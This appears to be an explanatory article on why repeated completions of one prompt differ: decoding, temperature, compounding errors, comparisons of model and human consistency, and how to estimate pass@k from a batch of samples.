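# Variation between completions of one prompt, and what picking the best of many shows about a language model

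## Completions, sampling and selection: the basic terms

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. A user supplies a prompt, such as a question, an instruction or the first lines of a story, and the program produces a continuation, called a completion. The same prompt rarely produces the same completion twice. If a user asks a model for a proof or a sonnet a hundred times, the results will differ, sometimes only in wording and sometimes so much that one is nonsense and another would pass for an expert's work. People who notice this often generate many completions and show others the best one as a sign of what the model can do. Judging such an example requires a rough understanding of how the model generates text and a little probability.

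### How one token follows another

Language models process text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why AI systems behave differently from run to run, describes how a model generates text. The model takes in all the text so far and computes a raw score for every token in the vocabulary. A formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. A separate procedure, the decoder, then picks one token and appends it to the text, and the process repeats with the longer text.

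In one worked example, a customer-service program has four possible next tokens: look up the order, escalate the case, ask for clarification, and deny the request. Their scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0, which the softmax turns into probabilities of about 64%, 20%, 14% and 2%.

Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, compares picking a token to throwing a dart blindfolded at a line divided into pieces, one per token, each as long as that token's probability. The dart hits the longest piece most often, but in the customer-service example more than a third of throws land elsewhere. Aboulalaâ also warns against the common phrase "predict the next best word", because the model outputs the whole list of probabilities and choosing one token is a separate step with its own rules. Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability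 Simplex*, likewise treat decoding as a separate layer on top of the model's scores. The deliberate randomness is in that layer, since the model computes the same probabilities every time given the same text and numerical conditions.

### Temperature, greedy decoding and truncation

The setting that matters most to the draw is temperature. The decoder divides every score by the temperature before applying the softmax, so a low temperature exaggerates the differences between tokens and a high one shrinks them. Hydari and Iqbal's four scores give these probabilities:

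| Temperature | Look up order | Escalate | Ask | Deny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.9% | 8.7% | 4.3% | 0.1% |
| 1.0 | 63.7% | 20.2% | 14.2% | 1.9% |
| 2.0 | 45.3% | 25.5% | 21.4% | 7.9% |

The scores and their ranking are the same in all three rows. Temperature changes how widely the decoder explores the probabilities that the model supplies, but it does not change what the model knows, as *On Applications of Natural Language Processing and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) makes explicit. Temperature can still change how often a good completion turns up, so a claim about how often a model succeeds is incomplete without the temperature.

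As the temperature falls towards zero, sampling turns into greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token. Greedy decoding looks only one token ahead, so it may not find the most probable text as a whole, and it tends to fall into repetition. Its output is also unrepresentative of what sampling produces. If the most likely token had a probability of 45% at every step, a sampled run of ten tokens would match the greedy run about once in 2,900 tries. It is therefore hard to justify treating the greedy completion as the model's real answer and all other completions as noise around it.

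Greedy decoding also does not guarantee the same text each time. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines, September 2025) reports a test in which one open model, given the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" a thousand times at temperature zero, produced 80 different texts. All thousand completions were identical for the first 102 tokens; then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". They differed because the server processes many users' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which it adds up rounded numbers. This can change the scores slightly, which is enough to change which token ranks first when two are nearly tied. When the researchers made the arithmetic independent of the batch, all thousand completions were identical.

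At ordinary temperatures, the problem is the unlikely tokens at the bottom of the list. Every token in the vocabulary keeps some probability, however absurd it would be. Aboulalaâ supposes that the implausible ones together hold 3%. A text of 500 tokens will then almost certainly contain at least one of them, and everything after it has to build on the mistake. Most systems therefore truncate the list before drawing. Top-k sampling keeps a fixed number of the most likely tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest group whose probabilities add up to a set share, say 90%, so the group shrinks where one token dominates and grows where many are plausible. A newer rule, min-p, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes, keeps only tokens whose probability is at least some fraction, perhaps a tenth, of the most likely token's. In the customer-service example at temperature 1,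 a top-p of 90% and a min-p of a tenth both remove "deny" and keep the other three. After truncation, a completion that needs a removed token cannot appear, however many times one draws.

### Why an early draw changes everything after it

Each drawn token becomes part of the text from which the model computes the next probabilities. A different fifth token therefore changes the probabilities for the sixth and every later token. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, Hydari and Iqbal count about 9.5 × 10^93 possible 20-token continuations.

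Most token swaps change only the wording, but some change the outcome. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) calls these forking tokens. For example, if the question is who Britain's head of state is, a completion that begins by giving the current year as 2021 will go on to name Queen Elizabeth, while one that gives 2024 will name King Charles. To find forking tokens, the researchers took a finished answer from GPT-3.5, now a very old model, swapped in other likely tokens at each position, and had the model finish the text many times from each swap. For one factual question, the correct answer was the most common outcome until the 34th token, where the outcomes converged on a wrong name. The original answer had been generated by greedy decoding, which takes the most likely token at every step, and this had led to the error.

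Later work found a similar effect at the first token of an answer. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) put factual questions to 16 open models. Where a model answered wrongly, they supplied the first token of the correct answer and let it continue. On answers longer than one token, this repaired between a fifth and a half of the errors, depending on the model, while a random first token lowered accuracy. As they acknowledge, the correct token gives away part of the answer, so the repaired share overstates what the models could have produced unaided. The hint repaired about two-thirds of the errors where the model had ranked the correct first token second to fifth, and under a third where it had ranked that token below the thousandth place. Sampling can pick a second-ranked token fairly often, so in such cases a model that fails under greedy decoding may succeed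 under sampling because of a single different token.

### Resampling and rewording

Completions also differ when the prompt differs, which is a separate kind of variation. Rewording a prompt changes the probabilities from which the decoder draws, while resending an identical prompt makes the decoder draw again from the same probabilities.

Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, measured both. They asked 12 models for unusual uses of a plastic bottle, with ten versions of the prompt and a hundred completions of each version from each model. Some versions changed the request substantially, for instance by assigning the model a creative persona, while others only added spelling mistakes. For the originality of the ideas, the choice of prompt accounted for 36% of the variation, the choice of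 model for 41%, and resampling for about 11%, with the rest due to particular pairings of model and prompt. For the number of ideas, the prompt accounted for 4%, the model for 51% and resampling for 34%. How much of the variation is chance therefore seems to depend on what one scores.

It also depends on how far the rewording goes. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) compared 42 models' answers to one prompt with their answers to close paraphrases of it. The average similarity was 0.821 within a single prompt and 0.781 across paraphrases, so answers to lightly reworded prompts differed only slightly more than repeated answers to the same prompt.

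People looking for a good completion often rewrite the prompt between attempts. Their attempts then come from more than one distribution, and part of the credit for the picked completion may belong to the person who found the better wording.

### Base models and further training

The probabilities come from training, which has two broad stages. In the first, developers produce a base model by adjusting the model's parameters, its billions of internal numbers, so that it assigns high probability to the text in a very large collection. In Aboulalaâ's words, high probability means "typical, not correct", because this stage trains the model only to predict what people are likely to have written next, whether or not it is true or well written.

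Developers then usually apply further training. They may train the model on examples of instructions with good responses (instruction tuning) or on people's preferences between responses (preference training), or they may reward completions that reach a goal, such as a correct solution (reinforcement learning). Nearly every public chatbot has had some of this training. Unlike changing the temperature, further training changes the model and therefore the scores.

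The distinction matters because the two kinds of model can differ in spread as well as average. Haase and colleagues cite earlier studies in which base models gave more varied outputs. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, warns that a model's success on one attempt and its success over hundreds can move in opposite directions.

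### The typical completion, the best one and the one picked

Those two measures of success are easy to confuse, and there is a third. One is the quality of a typical completion, which is what a user should expect from asking once. Another is the quality of the best completion in a set, whether or not anybody notices it. The third is the quality of the completion that a selector picks. The selector can be a person, a vote among the completions, or a scoring program. Its pick can never be better than the best completion in the set, and a selector that chose at random would deliver the typical quality on average.

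Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, make the same separation for problems with right and wrong answers. They measure the fraction of attempts that succeed, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds (called coverage), and the accuracy of the single answer that the system returns. The last two can differ because a system can generate the right answer but return a wrong one.

For a single prompt, the first two are linked by simple arithmetic. Let *p* be the success rate, the probability that one completion is good enough by some stated standard. One attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*. If the attempts are independent, all *k* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, and so the probability of at least one success is

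1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If a model has a success probability of *p* = 0.02 on each attempt, the probability of a hundred failures in a row is 0.98^100, or about 0.13, so a hundred attempts have an 87% chance of containing at least one success. Ten attempts have an 18% chance, and it takes 228 to reach 99%. The model does not improve during this process, and the hundredth completion has the same 2% chance of success as the first. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes extra computation of this sort, which can improve results without any lasting change to the model, from methods that update the model.

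The formula assumes that the attempts are independent and share one success rate. This seems a fair assumption for separate completions of one prompt at fixed settings, since Bay and Yearick found that the dependence between attempts at the same problem was close to zero. The formula goes wrong when *p* is an average over many problems. Suppose a model always solves two problems in a hundred and never solves the other 98. Its average success rate is 2%, so the formula predicts that a hundred attempts at each problem will solve 87 of them, but they still solve only two. The sound procedure, set out in *More Bang for the Buck* (2026), is to apply the formula to each problem separately and then average the results. This average is called pass@k, and estimating it from a finite batch of completions takes some care.

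The third quantity, how often the system returns a correct completion, depends on the selector. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) includes an example in which the selector finds a correct completion 88% of the time when the set contains one. If that selector chooses from a hundred completions by the model with *p* = 0.02, each completion has a 2% chance of being correct, the set has an 87% chance of containing a correct one, and the system has about a 76% chance of returning one. Keeping the selector's rate fixed at 88% is generous, because a larger set also contains more wrong completions that the selector could choose instead.

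Suppose someone shows a single excellent completion and truthfully says it was one of a hundred. If the model's success rate is 50%, about fifty of the hundred would be as good. At 2%, we would expect at least one. At 0.1%, a set of a hundred would still contain one nearly a tenth of the time, and a careful reader could find it. The text could be the same in all three cases, so we can't tell from it alone whether the completion is evidence about the model, the selector or luck.

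## Why the same prompt yields both poor and expert-level completions

The success rate *p* measures how often a completion is good, but it does not explain why a model that can write an expert's answer so often writes something worse. Random sampling of tokens explains only part of this, since most draws change the wording but not the quality. People who worked closely with GPT-3, a base model that OpenAI released in 2020, proposed three mechanisms: the model imitates writers of very different skill; a mistake early in a text leads to further mistakes; and the model's skills are so loosely connected that small details decide which of them it uses. All three came from reading the output of base models. Nearly every model the public uses today has had further training, so any of the three may no longer hold.

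### A mixture of writers

A base model learns to predict text by experts, students, cranks and people in a hurry, so it has to predict their errors as well as their insights. The pseudonymous blogger nost (2021), in *larger language models may disappoint you*, argued that much of the task is working out what mistakes the current writer is likely to make, "and making them right on cue". nost published the essay as an unfinished draft and no longer endorsed all of it, but this point helps explain why one prompt can yield both poor and expert-level completions. A model that continued every text as an expert would predict most text badly, and training would discourage it from doing so.

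A prompt seldom settles how skilled the writer is. A request to prove a theorem could stand at the top of a textbook page, a student's homework or a confused forum post, and the model has to spread its probability over all of them. If *w* stands for a kind of writer, the probability of a completion is a sum over writers:

P(completion | prompt) = Σ_*w* P(*w* | prompt) × P(completion | prompt, *w*)

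The first factor is how likely that kind of writer is, given the prompt. The second is how likely that writer would be to continue with this particular text. The success rate is a sum of the same form, with *p*_*w* for the rate at which writer *w* succeeds:

*p* = Σ_*w* P(*w* | prompt) × *p*_*w*

The following numbers are invented, but they show how the sum behaves.

| Kind of writer | Probability given the prompt | Writer's success rate | Contribution to *p* |
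|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 5% | 80% | 4.0% |
| Competent student | 35% | 20% | 7.0% |
| Careless amateur | 60% | 1% | 0.6% |
| All writers | 100% | | 11.6% |

About twelve of a hundred completions would be good, and four of those would be in the expert's style. A prompt that read like the opening of a journal article might raise the expert's share to 50% and lower the amateur's to 15%. The success rate would then be 47%, with no change to the model. This is why nost held that prompting tends to understate what a base model can do.

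The "writers" are a way of describing the probabilities, and the model need not contain anything like a list of them. Still, some early examples are hard to describe otherwise. In one session with GPT-3, a user set up a conversation with the physicist Stephen Hawking and asked how many cookies were on three plates with one cookie each. The model wrote "eight" as Hawking's answer. It then wrote the user's next line too, a polite correction that gave the answer as three. The model could evidently have produced the right answer when it wrote the wrong one. One session isn't enough to tell whether it was imitating a confused speaker or simply sampled a better token the second time.

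Developers now train chatbots to write as one kind of writer, a competent assistant. If that training worked perfectly, completions would no longer vary because the model was imitating different writers. Several recent comparisons suggest that training has removed much of this variation. *CogGym* (2026), which compares people with models on tests of cognition, sampled each model repeatedly at a temperature of 1 and measured the spread of its answers to each question. GPT-5.2 showed 72% of the spread found across people, Gemini 3.1 Pro 38%, Gemma 4 14% and Claude Opus 10%. If these models still sampled from the whole range of human writers, we would expect figures closer to 100%.

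*Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (2026), a study of how small words affect what readers infer, also used a temperature of 1 and got nearly the same rating each time. It attributes this to the model putting almost all of its probability on one response. Variation can also be low when there is no single right answer. In *Can LLMs Simulate Human Behavioral Variability?* (2025), the task was to list words by their initial sound, and even the most varied models produced fewer than half as many different words as people did.

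These results weaken the mixture account for chatbots but don't rule it out. A model can be consistent when it picks a rating from a short list and still be erratic when it writes a proof or an essay, which involves hundreds of choices. Models also differ widely, as the gap between GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus shows.

Another way to test the mixture account is to tell the model who is writing. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) did roughly this by giving models a profile of a survey respondent and asking for that person's answer ten times. Agreement between runs, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would give, was 0.97 or higher for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash on both survey questions, but 0.60 on one question and 0.77 on the other for GPT-5.4-mini. The high figures are weak support for the mixture account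 because the temperature was only 0.2, which would have steadied the answers anyway. The low figures are more informative because GPT-5.4-mini's answers varied despite both the profile and the low temperature.

The mixture probably still describes base models well. For a current chatbot, it seems most useful when the prompt doesn't set a standard, such as when a user asks for "a poem" without indicating what kind.

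### Mistakes that later tokens build on

Many completions start well and go wrong partway. Once the decoder has drawn a bad token, the model fits the rest of the text to that token, even if it had given the token a probability of only 5%. The mixture account leaves this out because it treats each completion as good or bad from the beginning.

nost gives an example from GPT-3 that starts as a nearly exact copy of the Wikipedia article on the sixth Harry Potter film. At the plot summary it turns into a story about a fan's dream. The headmaster, Dumbledore, dies and later turns up in the hospital wing, and the text ends as a short, cheerful film review. The model wrote three recognisable kinds of text, none of which belongs with the others.

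A small chance of error at each token can compound quickly. Suppose a task takes 100 tokens and the model has the same probability *r* of avoiding a fatal mistake at each one. It then completes the task with probability *r*^100.

| Reliability per token | Chance of completing 100 tokens | Length at which half of attempts fail |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% | 7 tokens |
| 99% | 37% | 69 tokens |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 tokens |

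If a completion is 100 tokens long and any wrong token ruins it, a model that is right 99% of the time at each token succeeds in a little over a third of its attempts. It therefore gives both excellent and useless completions of the same prompt. A model that is right 90% of the time almost never succeeds, and one that is right 99.9% of the time usually does. Success also depends on length, since at 1,000 tokens the 99.9% model succeeds only 37% of the time.

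The calculation's assumptions are crude. Many odd tokens do no harm, and the outcome tends to depend on a few forking tokens of the kind that Bigelow and colleagues located. The 99% figure is therefore better read as the chance of avoiding a fatal mistake, which is much higher than the chance of picking the best token. But the calculation does explain why a new attempt with the same prompt and model can succeed where the last one failed, since the new attempt starts without the old mistake in its text.

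In a base model, mistakes also compound through the mixture of possible writers, because a mistake is evidence about who is writing. Suppose an expert and a careless writer are equally likely at first, and the expert slips in 1% of lines and the careless writer in 30%. The chance of a slip in the first line is 15.5%. After a slip, the expert's probability falls from 50% to about 3% by Bayes' rule, and the chance of a slip in the next line rises to 29%. One unlucky draw therefore nearly doubles the error rate for the rest of the text. A base model that behaves this way is predicting text correctly, since authors who slip once tend to slip again.

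Models that reason at length can recover from some mistakes, because they write out their working before they answer and can include a check that rejects an earlier step. The mistaken token is still there, but later tokens no longer have to build on it. In the arithmetic above, if the model corrected nine out of ten fatal mistakes, its effective reliability would rise from 99% to 99.9% per token, and its chance of completing 100 tokens without an uncorrected fatal mistake would rise from 37% to 90%.

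A model can correct only the mistakes it recognises, and longer working also gives separate attempts more room to diverge. A model that answers at once has no chance to correct anything. In the experiment by Sok and colleagues, supplying the correct first token repaired many wrong answers, which suggests that early commitment still causes many errors in recent open models. Further training seems to have reduced this mechanism the least of the three, although the simple multiplication now overstates how fast errors accumulate. It should matter most in long tasks, where a rare uncorrected mistake has many chances to occur.

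### Loosely connected skills

The remaining proposal is that a model stores what it has learned in largely separate parts. After reading tens of thousands of samples, many from a blog-writing program built on GPT-2 and similar models, nost came to doubt that language models have skills in the usual sense. We normally expect a person who can sort a list of numbers to do so whether the request comes in plain English or as a programming exercise. The models' success at imitating one kind of person seemed nearly independent of their success at imitating thousands of others, as if the imitations were "the products of barely-coupled subsystems".

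An early GPT-3 user tested this by asking the model to sort lists of five integers. When the prompt described the task in plain English, the model sorted 28% of the lists correctly. With ten worked examples in the prompt, it sorted 50%. With no examples, but with a prompt written like documentation for the programming language Python, it sorted 76%. The Python-style prompt gave the model no extra information about how to sort, so the model must have had the same ability when it sorted only 28%.

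The test compares different prompts, so it bears only indirectly on why completions of a *single* prompt differ. But the model's own early tokens act as part of the prompt for everything that follows. Suppose a loosely worded request led half the completions to begin as Python code and half as ordinary prose, and the rates from the sorting test applied to each. The overall success rate would be 52%, and the difference between a good and a bad completion would come from which style the decoder happened to start in. This explanation is plausible, but the sorting test did not measure it.

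Another, less interesting explanation is that GPT-3 often failed to identify what the user wanted. nost retells an experiment on French-to-English translation in which many of the model's worst results were blank lines or another French sentence, rather than bad translations. An average score doesn't distinguish a model that translates badly from one that translates well but sometimes fails to identify the task. Some of the gap between the 28% and the 76% may have the same cause. Instruction tuning addresses this problem, so that part of the effect should now be much smaller.

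Models nonetheless remain sensitive to wording. *JudgeSense* (2026) examined models that grade other texts, a common use of current systems. Each model judged each item four times, twice under each of two wordings of the instructions. Verdicts differed more across wordings than between repeats of the same wording, so rewording had an effect beyond the model's ordinary noise. The effect was especially strong when the task was to give a rating rather than to choose between options.

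Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, looked for a cause inside the network. They gave 46 models 433 short everyday problems, such as whether a city to the north of someone is still to the north after that person turns around. Replacing the city with a painting made the models less accurate, even though the logic was the same. The researchers also examined attention heads, the parts of a network that carry information from one token to another. Some heads responded to the logical relation ("north of"), and others to the incidental content (the city or the painting). Switching off the content-sensitive heads disturbed the pattern of human-like answers far more than switching off the relation-sensitive ones.

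That is reasonable evidence for the loose connection nost suspected. The network contains the general rule, but its answer often depends on other things. Most of the detailed analysis used Gemma 4 12B, a small open model that got 61% of the problems right. DeepSeek-R1 scored 90% and GPT-5.2 87%, so the strongest models avoid many of these errors. The researchers could not look inside GPT-5.2 to find out how.

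Together, the newer results suggest that loose connections between a model's skills now explain differences between prompts better than differences between completions of one prompt. If a model grades a text consistently under one wording of a prompt but differently under another, its skills may well be fragmented, but resampling will seldom reveal this. Anyone looking for a better completion would do well to try another wording as well as resample.

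### How a person gets half a test wrong

People also produce both good and bad work, so one might ask what is unusual about a model that does. nost answered with the example of a 50% score on a mathematics test. The table lists the essay's five ways of getting that score and what each would imply if the same test were given again.

| Why half the answers are wrong | What a second sitting would show |
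|---|---|
| The student knows the techniques for half the questions and is lost on the rest | The same questions wrong again |
| The student can do every question but gets tired or distracted | Mistakes mostly late in the test or during lapses |
| The student can do every question but fails half the time, at random | A different set of questions wrong |
| The student can do every question but stumbles over certain phrasings, such as "solve for X" instead of "find X" | The same questions wrong until someone rewords them |
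| The student plays a character of unspecified skill and, after one stray mistake, keeps making it to stay in character | Some papers nearly all right and others nearly all wrong |

According to nost's essay, people fail because they lack knowledge or their attention lapses, while random failure, sensitivity to phrasing and playing a character are very common in language models. Playing a character reflects the mixture of writers discussed earlier. The essay also held that as models improved, they would make fewer mistakes, but the mistakes would be no more sensible.

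When a person gets half the questions right, we assume they have learned the techniques behind their right answers, and we expect them to solve similar questions tomorrow. Lapses complicate this only slightly, since a rested student should do better. We can't conclude the same from a model's 50% score if its failures are random or depend on phrasing. A correct solution then shows that the model can produce one, but gives much less reason to expect another on the next question.

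Suppose two students each score 50% on their first attempt at a test, one because they have learned only half the techniques and the other because they fail at random half the time. After ten attempts, the first student will still have solved only half the questions, while the second will have solved any given question at least once with probability 1 − 0.5^10, or about 99.9%. Generating many completions and keeping the best one therefore helps a lot with random failure and hardly at all with missing knowledge.

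nost may have drawn the contrast too sharply. One reason is that people often decline to answer when they are unsure. A student who has a 30% chance of guessing a solution may leave the page blank, whereas a model under ordinary sampling writes something. The student's partial knowledge stays hidden, and so when it improves it seems to turn suddenly from ignorance into understanding. The model's partial knowledge shows up as a mixture of right and wrong answers. Some of what looks like random failure in models may therefore be a habit of guessing that people have learned to suppress.

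People also give absurd answers at a fairly steady rate. In a survey, around 4% of respondents may agree that lizard people rule the earth, and around 5% of atheists may report believing in God. Boredom, jokes and misreading probably account for much of this. But some respondents defend their answers when challenged, so not all of these answers are slips they would correct if asked again. A few absurd completions are weak evidence that a model can't reason, just as these answers are weak evidence that people in general can't.

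The study by Studdiford and Lupyan is more direct evidence against the claim that only models are sensitive to phrasing. In one set of problems, a drink or dish is on the table while someone turns on the stove, and the question is whether it gets warmer or colder. When it was coffee, 79% of people correctly answered that it gets colder, but fewer than 1% did when it was stew. The logic is identical, but stew evidently makes people think of a pot on the stove. This resembles the way models fail when the wording changes between "solve for X" and "find X". Gemma 4 12B was even more sensitive than people to such changes, and its errors partly matched theirs, so the difference between models and people may be one of degree.

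### People and models on repeated questions

The most direct way to check the contrast is to ask people and models the same questions more than once. Early results fitted nost's description. In *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023) found that the models of the time performed close to chance on some judgments about language and often changed their answers when asked again.

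Dentella, Günther and Leivada followed up with *Language in vivo vs. in silico* (2025), which asked ChatGPT-4 ten times whether each of 40 sentences was grammatical and compared its answers with those of 80 people on the same sentences. ChatGPT-4 was right 80% of the time and people 76%. The model changed its answer from one asking to the next 12.5% of the time, and people 9.6%.

These figures allow a rough test of whether the errors are random. If someone answers yes-or-no questions correctly with probability *a*, independently each time and equally on every question, two successive answers will differ with probability 2*a*(1 − *a*). That would be 36% for people at 76% accuracy and 32% for the model at 80%. The observed rates are about a quarter of that for people and two-fifths for the model. Both therefore mostly repeated their mistakes, and only a minority of the errors look random. The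 model was slightly less consistent, but on this task it behaved much more like a student with gaps in knowledge than like one who fails at random. The researchers collected the model's answers in September 2023 from ChatGPT-4, which is now a very old system.

Moskvina, Montero and colleagues (2026) ran a larger comparison in *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages*. They adapted an existing English test into 11 more languages. Each item gives a short scenario and asks a yes-or-no question, such as whether Mary deceived Lucy if "Lucy was deceived by Mary". In each of the 12 languages, 40 native speakers and 40 separate runs of each of three models at default settings answered 40 items three times each. An item counted as stable if all three answers were right or all three were wrong.

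Grok-3 was more consistent than people in nine languages and about as consistent in the other three. DeepSeek-V3 was more consistent than people in seven languages and less consistent only in Greek. GPT-4o was less consistent than people in nine languages, about equal in English and Catalan, and more consistent in Spanish. People were more accurate in nearly every case. Their estimated accuracy was between 94% and 98% in every language, while the models' ranged from 51% to 94%.

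DeepSeek-V3's 51% in Japanese is the case closest to the test with half the answers wrong. The model almost never changed its answer, whereas random failure at that rate would produce three matching results on only about a quarter of the items. It may have handled some sentence structures correctly and consistently misread others, or it may have given the same yes-or-no answer to nearly everything. Either way, its failures were not random, and drawing more completions would have gained almost nothing.

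People's errors are fairly stable too. Studdiford and Lupyan gave their everyday problems to a second group of 70 people and later repeated the questions each person had missed. Participants' accuracy on the two occasions correlated at 0.60, well short of the 1 that would mean perfect agreement, but many people justified their wrong answers when asked to explain them. Inattention and guessing therefore can't explain all the errors. The researchers did not retest the models in the same way.

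On personality questionnaires, however, models' scores varied far more than people's. *A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025) compared retested people with 100 runs of each of several models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B. The gap remained even on the traits where the larger models were steadiest, and the models were also more sensitive to rewording. This may be because a model, unlike a person, has no fixed personality to report, so its answers come from something like the mixture of writers it learned from. If so, a model's stability depends heavily on whether the question determines the answer.

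Most studies that repeat questions to newer models don't include a human comparison. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (2026) collected two rounds of answers to patients' questions about breathing problems, giving 150 pairs of answers per model. The two answers were clinically consistent in 94% of pairs for ChatGPT-5.5, 89% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 85% for Grok 4.1. They contradicted each other outright in one, three and five pairs respectively. Without doctors answering the same questions twice, we can't tell whether 94% is more or less consistent than doctors would be.

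Consistent answers can also be wrong. *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (2026) tested models five times on a set of exam questions about Scrum, a method of managing software projects. Gemini 3 Flash's scores were almost identical every time under its steadiest prompt, but the study warns that a model can also consistently misread restrictive wording or choose a plausible wrong option.

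None of these studies settles whether models fail differently from people who half understand a subject. The direct comparisons use short judgments and questionnaires, which leave little room for one completion to be expert and another nonsense, and their models are at least a generation old. People are also hard to retest. *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans* (2025) avoided repeated items because fatigue and motivation affect people's answers, and because people may take a repeated question as a hint that their first answer was wrong. A model that sees each question in a fresh conversation gets no such hint, and its consistency depends largely on the temperature. A better test would give people and current reasoning models the same hard problems several times, some unchanged and some reworded, with gaps long enough for the people to forget their earlier answers.

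## Drawing the completions and estimating how often a good one appears

To estimate how often a good completion appears, an evaluator first decides what counts as a success and fixes the prompt and settings, then draws a batch of completions independently and estimates the success rate from the number that succeed. This method works regardless of why the completions differ. Choosing the standard or the number of attempts after reading the completions can make the success rate look much higher than it is.

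### Setting up the count

Most research on repeated attempts judges success by an automatic test. An early example is *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), in which Chen, Tworek and colleagues tested Codex on 164 hand-written programming problems. Codex is a family of GPT models that OpenAI trained further on public computer code. A completion succeeded if it passed the problem's unit tests, which run the code on sample inputs and check the outputs. Researchers had often scored generated code by its resemblance to a reference solution, but Chen and colleagues found that Codex's wrong programs often resembled the reference more closely than its working ones did.

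Tests and answer keys can also be wrong. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, drew up to 10,000 completions per problem and found several examples. One model produced the listed answer to every grade-school mathematics problem except one, whose answer key was wrong. Of 300 software problems, 34 had tests that could pass a solution on one run and fail it on the next, so the researchers ran those tests 11 times and took the majority result. Of the 122 competitive programming problems they checked, 35 had tests that rejected solutions listed as correct.

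A test that wrongly accepts some bad completions does more harm as the number of attempts grows. If it passes one bad completion in a thousand, a hundred bad completions have about a 10% chance of producing at least one false success, and a thousand have a 63% chance. A test that checks only the final number also accepts lucky guesses.

The sampling settings to fix include the temperature, any truncation rule and the maximum length. Brown and colleagues used a temperature of 0.5 for formal proofs and 0.6 for mathematics and competitive programming. For software repair they used 1.6, after trying four temperatures on 50 of the test problems. The decoder also matters. Ji and colleagues designed one that spreads probability over good alternatives in case the user draws several completions. At a temperature of 0.9, it raised one small model's accuracy on a set of mathematics problems from 53.0%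 to 71.6% without changing the model.

Independent completions all start from the same prompt, and none can use the output of another. If a model reads the error message from its last attempt before trying again, its success rate changes from one attempt to the next, and the formula 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k* no longer applies.

The chance that at least one attempt succeeds can depend heavily on how the attempts are related. Suppose each of ten attempts has a 10% chance of success. If they are independent, the chance of at least one success is 65%. If they are all copies of the same text, it is 10%. If exactly one of the ten always succeeded, it would be 100%, even though each attempt alone would still have a 10% chance.

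Helcig and Jaggi (2026), in *Self-Repulsive Sampling for Diffusion Language Models*, prove that this last case is the extreme. Coordinating *K* attempts without changing their individual success rates can raise coverage by at most (1 − 1/*K*)^*K* above its independent value, which is 35 percentage points for ten attempts and never more than 37. Their method works on diffusion language models, which fill in a blanked-out text over several passes instead of writing from left to right. It steers each of ten parallel completions away from tokens the others have already chosen. For one model, this raised coverage on grade-school mathematics by about seven points over independent draws.

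The total should include every completion, even blank ones and those that ran out of space. The number of attempts should also be fixed beforehand. Suppose a model's success rate is 2%, and many people each draw completions until the first good one appears, then report "one in *N*". The reported rates will average about 8%, four times the true rate, because some people will succeed early and report rates such as one in three or one in ten.

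### From a count to pass@k

Let *n* be the number of completions drawn for a problem and *c* the number of correct ones. The natural estimate of the success rate *p* is *c*/*n*. Chen and colleagues show that substituting this estimate for *p* in the formula for the chance that *k* attempts include a success gives a result that is too low on average. The curve (1 − *p*)^*k* bends upward, so a batch with fewer successes than expected raises the estimated chance of failure by more than a batch with equally many extra successes lowers it. If the true rate is 10%, the chance of a success in five attempts is 0.410, but the estimate from batches of 20 completions averages 0.378.

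Their estimator avoids this by asking what would happen if we picked *k* of the *n* completions at random, without picking any of them twice. Write C(*n*, *k*) for the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. There are C(*n*, *k*) possible groups, and C(*n* − *c*, *k*) of them contain no correct completion. The estimate is the share of groups that contain at least one:

pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

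If there are fewer than *k* wrong completions, every group must contain a correct one and the estimate is 1.

To see why this is right on average, consider any single group of *k* completions. It consists of *k* independent draws from the model, so the chance that all of them are wrong is exactly (1 − *p*)^*k*. The estimator averages over all such groups. The groups overlap, but an average of quantities that share an expected value has that same expected value whether or not they overlap. Chen and colleagues reach the same result by algebra. The count *c* follows a binomial distribution, and summing over its possible values *i* gives

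E[C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)] = Σ_*i* C(*n* − *k*, *i*) *p*^*i* (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *i*) = (1 − *p*)^*k*

The first step uses the identity C(*n*, *i*) × C(*n* − *i*, *k*) = C(*n*, *k*) × C(*n* − *k*, *i*). The second step factors out (1 − *p*)^*k*. The remaining terms are the probabilities of a binomial distribution, so they add up to 1.

Suppose 20 completions include 2 correct ones and we want pass@5. Of the 15,504 possible groups of five, 8,568 contain only wrong completions, so the estimate is 1 − 8,568/15,504, or 0.447. Plugging 10% into the simple formula gives 0.410. That would be the right answer if we knew the true rate was exactly 10%, but here the 10% is an estimate from 20 draws. Using the simple formula is equivalent to putting each completion back before picking the next, so the same wrong completion can use up two of the five attempts.

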